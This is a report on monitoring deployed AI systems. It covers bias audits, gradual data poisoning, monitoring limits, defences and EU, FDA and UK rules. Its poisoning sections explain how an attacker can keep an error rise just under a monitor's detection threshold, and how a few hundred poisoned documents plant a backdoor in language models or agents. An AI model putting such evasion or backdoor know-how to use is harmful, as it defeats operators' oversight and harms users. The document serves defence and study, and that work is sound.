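Test accounts could have helped separate these explanations, because their behaviour doesn't change with the news. Researchers call them "sock puppets", which *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes as automated accounts that imitate users and differ only in the feature under study. If accounts that keep doing exactly the same thing suddenly receive more posts from one side, the cause can't be a change in their own habits, but it could still be a change in what other people post and share.

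*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) compares each test browser's YouTube recommendations before and after it visits news articles, and also compares groups of browsers that visit different kinds of articles. Each browser starts fresh and watches a sports video. Six groups of browsers then visit 20 news articles each, with a different political leaning or type of misinformation for each group.

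A negative result from test accounts can be misleading. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts posing as users aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, accounts that only watched partisan videos didn't get noticeably more recommendations for such videos. The researchers had to add active searches, and then checked about 60 recommended videos per account to confirm that TikTok had detected the intended leaning. An auditor who skipped that check might have concluded that TikTok treats both sides alike, when it hadn't yet detected the accounts' leanings.

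Such audits can also come too late to act on. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes an audit that ran 180 automated sessions a day on YouTube's French news section from 17 January 2022 until the first round of the presidential election on 10 April. People labelled the recommended videos by source and political orientation. The study appeared more than four years after the vote.

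Language models are easier to audit because the researcher can write both halves of a matched pair. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a method from Anthropic in which a model receives requests for and against the same position. An AI judge compares the two answers for even-handedness and rates each for refusal and for hedging, such as added caveats. If the answers against a position contain more caveats than the answers for it, the model favours that position even though it has helped both sides.

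*Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts that differed only in the countries involved. Two versions of Qwen3.5 rejected the scenario's premise for just one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Leaving out the pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially reduced both models' bias scores. A single score would not have shown whether the models analysed the countries differently or declined to discuss one of them.

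The language of a test can also affect its results. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt was written in. An audit conducted only in English could therefore find a stable stance that speakers of another language never encounter. An operator who charts political slant should keep a separate set of pairs for each language.

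### Who decides what is neutral?

Common definitions of fairness can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a spam filter misses 5% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail in every language, but spam makes up half the mail in language A and a fifth in language B.

| Measure | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail blocked | 1% | 1% |
| All messages judged wrongly | 3% | 1.8% |
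| Blocked messages that were legitimate | 1% | 4% |

The filter looks equally good for both languages on the first measure, worse for A on the second and worse for B on the third. Adjusting the chart can't settle which measure matters. Optimising for one measure can also worsen results on another. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested an income model trained to give men and women similar shares of positive predictions. Those shares differed by only 0.4 points overall, but by 32 points among people who actually had high incomes.

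One way to choose which mistake to prioritize is to compare the harm each does. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues prioritized missed cases, at a fixed rate of alarms, because each hour's delay in treating septic shock lowers survival by about 7.6%. The choice is harder when a false alarm also does serious harm, or when the groups disagree about which mistake is worse.

Political neutrality has no common measure. A news feed could give both sides equal space, reflect what publishers produce, or follow what readers choose, and these approaches usually produce different feeds. A score near the centre of a political test doesn't prove balance either, because a model that answered at random would tend to score there too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes that when small models score near the centre, it is often because their answers barely respond to the questions.

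Equal treatment can also be the wrong goal. A model asked to argue that a vaccine is safe, and then that it is dangerous, should add more caveats to the argument with less evidence behind it. A strict matched-pair test would count that difference as bias. *Poli-Bias* reduces the problem by using scenarios to which the same law applies, but people on either side of a conflict may deny that two cases are equivalent.

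The operator has to choose a standard for bias and write it down before looking at the results. Reviewers with opposing views can independently label a set of reference cases, and the cases they agree on can serve as the test. The disputed cases belong on a separate list, where a change in the system's answers doesn't count as an error but still shows that the system's stance has moved.

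## What can monitoring do against gradual poisoning?

Monitoring can limit the harm from gradual poisoning but can't rule it out. An attacker who kept the filter's error rate only slightly above normal could cause about 630,000 wrong decisions in a year while staying near the limit of what monitoring can detect. Frozen test data, old versions of the system and records of where its training data came from can catch or undo some of the harm that a monitoring chart misses.

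### How poisoning differs from drift

In gradual poisoning, an attacker chooses the size, timing and target of the change, and may know that a monitor exists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, advises operators to treat slow changes as probable drift and abrupt ones as a probable attack. That rule works for fast attacks, such as the bursts of false reports that Gmail faced, but an attacker can evade it by making the change slowly.

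Mistaking poisoning for drift can make the damage worse. The guidance recommends regular retraining on recent data to correct drift, but if that data is poisoned, each retraining adds more poison to the system.

An attack can also coincide with a real change. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), poisoned examples may then contradict what is really happening, causing the system to adapt too slowly or in the wrong direction. The filter's operator would see errors rise just as a new kind of scam appeared, and could easily attribute them to the scam instead of an attack.

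### The harm that a threshold leaves

The limit comes from the same approximation as the formula for slow drift. If p is the normal error rate and d a constant rise above it, each audited item adds about d² / (2p(1 − p)) to the evidence. Multiplying by n items, setting the total equal to log(average run length) and solving for d gives the rise that stays near the edge of detection:

d ≈ √[2p(1 − p) × log(average run length) / n].

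In the running example, a year of audits covers 182,500 items, so d is about 0.17 percentage points. That is 1,700 extra mistakes a day, or about 630,000 in the year. The table repeats the calculation for other periods, with the same number of false alarms per year in both audit columns.

| How long the rise lasts | Rise near the edge, 500 audits a day | Extra mistakes, 500 audits a day | Extra mistakes, 1,000 audits a day |
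|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.60 points | 180,000 | 130,000 |
| 90 days | 0.35 points | 310,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 year | 0.17 points | 630,000 | 460,000 |
| 5.5 years | 0.07 points | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |

Doubling the audits cuts the harm only by a factor of about 1.4, because the evidence grows with the square of the rise. To halve the harm, the operator would need about four times as many audits.

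These figures are cautious in the same way as the 47 days for a sudden change. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an attacker who knows how often a CUSUM chart raises false alarms and reduces the size of the change accordingly. It finds that the largest total damage grows with the square root of the average run length. With the filter's numbers, its formulas give a maximum average of about 215,000 wrong decisions before an alarm. Accepting ten times as many false alarms would cut that maximum to about a third, whereas it shortened the delay for a sudden change only from 47 days to 39.

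The formulas assume a continuous stream of evidence and a chart tuned to the exact change that occurs. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to separate observations and shows that Lorden's delay formula no longer holds when the attacker shrinks the change as false alarms become rarer.

How quickly a chart detects a small rise depends heavily on the size of rise it is designed for. In a chart designed for a rise to 2.5%, the running total tends to fall whenever the true rise is below 0.24 points. With the safe threshold of 13.8, that chart would take more than five years to react to a rise of 0.17 points. A second chart designed for a rise of 0.17 points would take about 90 days if the operator set its threshold to give exactly 1 million audits between false alarms, but it would need a baseline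 from much more than 30 days of audits.

Control engineers already rate detectors by how much damage can go undetected, as well as by how often they raise false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) applies both measures to CUSUM and to a detector that checks one measurement at a time. An AI operator could do the same by reporting the 630,000 alongside the 5.5 years between false alarms.

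### A small number of documents can be enough

Some monitors check the training data instead of the system's errors, and raise an alarm if the share of suspicious material is too high. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found a serious weakness in this approach. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents created a backdoor by teaching a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally.

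With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work in any of them with 100. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

A limit on the share of bad data therefore becomes weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer accepts a dataset if no more than 0.001% of its text is suspicious. If poisoned documents were the same average length as the study's, this limit would allow about 70 of them in the smallest model's standard training set, fewer than the number that failed. It would allow about 1,500 in the largest model's training set, six times the 250 that worked. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the larger set, so a random check of 10,000 documents would have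 less than a 2% chance of including one, assuming the poisoned documents were of typical length for the set.

Adding clean data is a doubtful remedy for the same reason. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests it to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. But *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, even for a more complex behaviour in which an AI agent takes a harmful action.

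Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In later studies, survival varied with the planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviour in agents survived several stages of otherwise clean training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival. After clean instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models at least about ten times as large kept less than 15%.

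None of this shows that 250 messages could raise the filter's overall error rate by 0.17 points. A backdoor changes a model's response to one rare phrase, and causing a general decline in accuracy may take far more poisoned data. Anthropic also notes that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Frozen references

To find a change that builds up over many updates, the operator needs test data that the updates can't influence. For the filter, this could be last year's 182,500 audited messages, as long as nobody uses them for training or choosing settings.

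Suppose a year of normal retraining changes 1% of the filter's decisions on these messages, half for the better and half for the worse. Chance alone would change the total number of errors by about 43. A rise of 0.17 points adds about 310 errors, so a single overnight test would reveal it. But the operator has to compare the filter with its version from a year ago, because one month's share of the rise, about 26 errors, could be due to chance.

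The operator can add recent audited messages to cover new kinds of mail, but should store them separately so that the original set stays the same.

A reference can also be a set of established facts. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a fixed store of relationships between medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data raised harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The second figure would be lower in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer there than in the test.

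### Voting among older models

Old versions of a system can also help make its decisions. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose training a new model each month on that month's data alone, then taking a majority vote among the latest models. If 24 models vote, an attack that began eight months ago can have affected at most eight of them. If the other 16 favour an answer by 13 votes to 3, that answer wins by at least 13 to 11, however the newer eight vote.

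Wang and Feizi applied this to news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. Using 24 monthly models, they proved that a sizeable share of the answers would stay the same under any attack that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The guarantee holds no matter how much data the attacker poisons, but it assumes that the attacker can't falsify the data's arrival dates.

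This stops quick attacks from working, but an attack that lasts two years can reach all 24 models. Relying on old data also reduces accuracy when the world changes quickly. A single model trained on the latest month correctly sorted 59% of world news headlines, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel headlines, the model trained on 12 months did better, sorting 62% correctly against 52%.

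### Records of where data came from

Screening the content of training data often fails because well-made poisoned examples look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly filters and an AI judge on 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the training text removed the more unnatural kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

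The operator can also check records of the data's origin. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a signed log that people can add to but not edit, and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that no longer match if someone alters the data. These measures reveal tampering after the data is received, but they won't catch a report that was false when it arrived.

The records become more useful once the operator has found one bad item. If the filter learns from user reports, the operator can look up everything the same account submitted, along with reports from accounts created at the same time or in the same way. Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the bad data before the defender inspects it. The defender has this advantage only if it kept the data and its history. The advantage is also weaker for a filter that retrains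 every month, since the attacker can watch how each version behaves and adjust the next batch.

### Unpredictable audits

If reviewers always checked the first 500 messages after midnight, an attacker could leave those messages alone and the chart would stay flat. The operator should therefore choose the sample at random after the filter has made its decisions, and hide the selection from anyone who supplies or manages training data. The figure of 630,000 is already based on such audits, so random sampling doesn't reduce it, but there would be no limit if the attacker could predict the audits.

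Some public sources, such as Wikipedia, release copies of their pages on known dates. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that data collectors copy the pages in random order, so that an attacker has to keep a false edit in place for longer and editors have more time to find it.

### Limits on updates, and rollback

An operator can block any update that worsens the filter's results on the frozen messages by more than a set amount. Small changes can still add up, as they do when an operator keeps resetting the baseline, so the operator should also limit how far the filter can move in total from the oldest trusted version. A real change in the mail may justify a larger update, but an attacker may strike at the same time, so someone should review the new training data before approving the exception.

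Poisoning that gets through is difficult to remove. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studied the common situation in which the defender has identified only part of the poison. Deleting that part and retraining from scratch healed only 40.68% of the poison, because the undiscovered examples corrupted the new model too. The paper's own repair method healed 93.72%. *MUBox* (2025) found that even when the defender knows all the bad data, methods for making a model "unlearn" it varied widely in effectiveness with the type of attack.

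Rolling back to an earlier version avoids this problem if the operator has saved one from before the poisoning. The operator also needs the matching training data and settings, and a good estimate of when the poisoning began. With a slow attack that date is uncertain, so it is safer to go back further than the date estimated from the chart.

An older version may be worse at handling current mail. If natural drift adds 0.5 points a year, a version from six months ago makes about 2,500 more mistakes a day than an up-to-date one, which is more than the 1,700 a day from the hidden poisoning. Rollback therefore works best as a starting point for retraining on data the operator has checked, unless the poisoning does harm that the error rate doesn't measure.

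### Behaviour that no audit contains

Charts can't detect a backdoor if the audits never include its trigger. Suppose the filter lets through any message that contains a certain phrase, and ten such messages arrive each day. The audits would include one about every 200 days. By then, reviewers would have found about 2,000 ordinary errors, so one more would not stand out. If the attacker hasn't used the phrase yet, neither the audits nor the frozen messages contain it.

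Standard tests have the same weakness. Pallakonda and colleagues found that benchmarks didn't separate their poisoned agents from clean ones. In their tests, a program that inspected each action before the agent carried it out caught every harmful action. It also flagged 1.73% of the legitimate actions, which would mean about 17,000 false alarms a day for a system that took 1 million legitimate actions a day. All the harmful actions in the test used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the program would catch harmful actions that use other commands.

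The closest equivalent for the filter is to run an old version on all incoming mail and compare every decision with the current version's. If the two versions normally disagree on 1% of messages, the ten messages containing the phrase would be hidden among 10,000 other disagreements each day. Grouping the disagreements by shared words or senders could make those ten stand out. But the comparison fails if both versions were built on the same poisoned model.

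## What do regulators require, and who acts on an alarm?

Every monitoring method depends on someone deciding to monitor and responding to the alarm. The law increasingly requires monitoring for AI in medicine and other high-risk areas. But the main rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom set no limit on detection delay or false alarms, and they do not cover most spam filters, recommenders and assistants.

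### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, responsible for monitoring it in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the current wording. Article 72 requires the provider to write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies with the Act, with effort proportionate to the risk. It doesn't specify a statistical method, so a provider that reads complaints every few months and one that runs a CUSUM chart on daily audits could both argue that they comply.

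The European Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment that replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

EU law on medical devices comes closer to a statistical rule. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents. But each manufacturer chooses the test and the observation period, so the rule doesn't guarantee quick detection.

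Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. For medical devices, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

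These deadlines start when someone learns of a serious incident, and an alarm on a chart doesn't count as one unless someone connects it to actual harm. A triage tool could underrate the urgency of slightly more patients each month without starting any deadline, as long as each bad outcome looks like an ordinary complication.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, a date the July amendment didn't change. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems and set their requirements, so the monitoring duties have little to apply to until those rules start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, which according to the National Law Review include medical devices.

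Even after those dates, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption does not account for drift, which can make a tool worse without any change to its design.

The amendment makes it easier to look for hidden bias. To chart groups separately, an operator has to know who belongs to which group, and privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. A new Article 4a allows operators to use such data to find and correct certain biases, even in systems that aren't high-risk, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends. An operator could still keep daily error counts for each group, which are enough to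 draw the chart.

### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI tools that count as medical devices. It traditionally assumed in its reviews that a device would stay the same after authorisation. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes the main alternative, the predetermined change control plan, for which the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will develop and test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

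A planned update also helps with monitoring, because it gives the operator a known date for a before-and-after comparison. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's changes, not a software update to a hospital's mammography equipment like the one that tripled the recall rate in the British screening example.

The FDA is still working out how to monitor that kind of drift. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on monitoring tools and on what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper contains 26 questions, some of them about monitoring, and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The agency also has a research programme on detecting changed inputs and monitoring outputs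 (FDA, *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*).

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On 3 December 2026, the patient-safety non-profit ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had discussed the contract at a conference in November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to measure device performance over time, but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

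*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a more ambitious project, a nationwide system that tracks clinical AI in real time. Participating hospitals would provide 12 months of data, and ECRI would publish dashboards and independent evaluations. Yesil writes that hospital recruitment will continue until March 2027 and that the project is not immediate enforcement. It is therefore too early to know how quickly the system will detect a decline or who will have to respond.

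The main statistical advantage would come from combining hospitals. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, each hospital checks 20 cases a day, and the error rate rises to 12% at every hospital. If false alarms are limited to one every 5.5 years, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 252 days for a single hospital and 31 days for ten hospitals together. But if the tool gets worse at just one of the ten, the combined chart would take about eight years to detect it. ECRI would therefore need a chart for each hospital as well as a combined one.

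### The United Kingdom

The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance last reviewed in September 2024, says the developer of a medical device has a legal duty to carry out surveillance after the device reaches the market. The hospital or other organisation that adopts the device has to help, and the guidance says the safety standard DCB0160 makes monitoring a legal requirement in England and Wales. Staff can also report problems directly to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card system.

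The guidance tells adopters to monitor continuously for drift but gives no test, threshold or sample size. It also warns them not to assume that the developer will be fully liable for harm, because liability remains unsettled. A hospital therefore has a reason to keep its own audit records, even if the developer runs the main monitoring system.

### Intermediaries outside the rules

A spam filter, news recommender or general assistant usually isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so Articles 72 and 73 don't apply to it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but that duty doesn't require them to chart ordinary errors either.

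The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the risks of their services, including risks from their recommender systems, and pay for an independent audit. They must also take steps to reduce those risks. The July amendment's introduction calls these duties the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into such platforms, although the Commission's AI Office can still enforce the AI Act.

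Yearly audits are slow compared with a control chart. If the filter from the running example were used on a platform and its error rate rose to 2.5% just after an audit, it could make about 1.8 million extra mistakes before the next audit. Even then, the auditors might not notice the rise, because they check whether the platform meets its legal duties, which don't include a maximum error rate.

American health care has similar gaps. ECRI has told Congress that digital health products not covered by medical device rules have no standardised surveillance after they reach the market, which makes safety problems hard to find before they cause harm.

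### What happens in practice

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure doesn't show how many hospitals monitor a tool on their own initiative, or how many manufacturers follow the plans they have.

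Dolin and colleagues write that monitoring, where it takes place, often consists of clinicians manually checking average performance from time to time. Such checks can miss months of decline, especially in a single group of patients. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports the FDA's finding that, before deployment, manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict performance in changing conditions.

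Hospitals may also count on clinicians to catch errors as they use the tool. Schabacker questioned how much protection this gives. A hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray still doesn't know how often the clinician catches the AI's serious mistakes. To find out, it has to audit the combined decisions of the clinician and the tool.

### From alarm to action

Drug regulators validate and assess a signal before they decide what to do about it. To validate it, they check whether the data justify further work. They then assess whether the medicine caused the harm and how serious the risk is. In the MMRV case, the Datalink team validated and assessed the signal, and a separate advisory committee then changed the recommendation.

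An AI operator can follow the same sequence, with one more step for returning the system to use:

| Step | What it involves for an AI intermediary | Who should be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A chart crosses its threshold | Monitoring team |
| Validation | Checking whether the reviewers, the AI judge or the mix of cases changed | Audit staff outside the product team |
| Assessment | Comparing the current version with a saved one, and finding out who is affected | Engineers and a subject specialist, such as a clinician |
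| Action | Rolling back, restricting, repairing or switching off the system, or accepting the change | A named manager with authority over the product |
| Restart | Testing the repaired system and recording a new baseline | Someone who didn't make the repair |

The operator has to decide who will act on an alarm before one occurs. Health Data Management recommends specifying who can override a device immediately, who can suspend it across a hospital unit and who can declare it safe to use again, then testing the arrangement in drills. The person who can override the device should be on duty, because a nurse who sees a dangerous recommendation can't wait for a committee to decide.

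The AI Act will give several parties the power or duty to stop a high-risk system. A provider that finds its system doesn't comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If there is reason to think the system presents a risk, an organisation that uses it must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The authorities can restrict a system or order its withdrawal. During an investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of the problem. An engineer who wants to roll back quickly should therefore save a complete copy of the faulty version first.

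Switching a system off can do more harm than leaving the faulty system running. At a 2.5% error rate, the filter in the running example makes 25,000 mistakes a day. If a quarter of all mail is spam, turning the filter off would let 250,000 spam messages a day into inboxes. The operator needs a fallback, such as last month's version, and should test it regularly. A hospital can return to triage by nurses alone if it still has enough staff used to working without the tool.

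Investigation and repair can easily take longer than detection. The table adds three response times to the filter's detection delay, using the cautious figures from earlier. It assumes the fault continues in full until it is repaired. The one-day response time is about how long OpenAI took to restore the old GPT-4o, and the five-month one is about how long Facebook took to fix its ranking fault.

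| Change in the filter | Detection delay | Extra mistakes, repair after 1 day | Repair after 2 weeks | Repair after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise to 4% | 3.5 days | 90,000 | 350,000 | 3.1 million |
| Sudden rise to 2.5% | 47 days | 240,000 | 305,000 | 985,000 |
| Drift of 0.5 points a year | 259 days | 460,000 | 510,000 | 1.1 million |

For the sudden rise to 4%, having a saved version that engineers can restore in a day prevents far more mistakes than any improvement to the chart. For the slow drift, a two-week investigation adds only about 10% to the total number of mistakes, so the operator has time to validate the alarm carefully before acting.

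### Should the law require statistical guarantees?

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in digital health should be "statistically valid", meaning it should have stated error rates, assumptions fixed in advance and results that others can reproduce. They propose testing first for a change in the data. If there is one, they would test whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically important margin, then look for the patients most affected. The proposal covers only models that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores, and excludes language models.

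The argument for making this compulsory is that voluntary monitoring is too unreliable. Judging by the 9% figure, most manufacturers don't plan surveillance unless someone requires it. Patients can't tell whether a hospital monitors its AI tools well, so good monitoring does little for the hospital's reputation. Stated error rates would also let a regulator distinguish a monitor that can detect a decline from one that only produces reports.

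The proposal has technical weaknesses, some of which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge. Correct answers to check outputs against are scarce, and tests on complex data may need very large samples. Operators test performance only if a first test detects a change in the data, so if that test misses a change, nobody checks performance. The tests also compare two fixed periods, so operators who run them every month would need to correct for repeated testing.

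Cost is a serious objection. ArentFox Schiff argues that regulating AI throughout its life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the health care market. This argument has some support, because a small company needs as many audits as a large one to detect the same decline. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes 23,400 audits by the cautious formula. If each takes a clinician five minutes, that is 1,950 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A large company can spread this cost over thousands of hospitals, while a small one may have ten customers. Pooled data, like the data ECRI plans to collect, would reduce this disadvantage.

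Alarm fatigue is another concern. A hospital with 30 AI tools, each tested monthly at the 5% level, would get about 18 false alarms a year, and its staff might start to ignore alarms. A better-designed rule could reduce this risk by limiting the total number of false alarms per hospital instead of setting a level for each test.

It is harder to stop operators from judging themselves too favourably. Under Article 72, the provider designs the monitoring, runs it and evaluates the results. A statistical guarantee doesn't remove that conflict of interest, because the provider still chooses what counts as an error and which period serves as the baseline. EU authorities can demand documents and test data, and for the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to keep its records. But they need some reason to investigate. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the move towards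 monitoring AI in real use will help only if authorities enforce it properly and someone pays for it.

As a modest first step, regulators could require operators to publish what their monitoring can detect before setting a minimum standard. The filter's operator could do this in one sentence, stating that with 500 random audits a day, the monitor detects a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5% in about 47 days and averages one false alarm every 5.5 years. Independent reviewers could recheck a random part of the audit sample to confirm the error counts. A standard that limited only false alarms would be useless, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet it.
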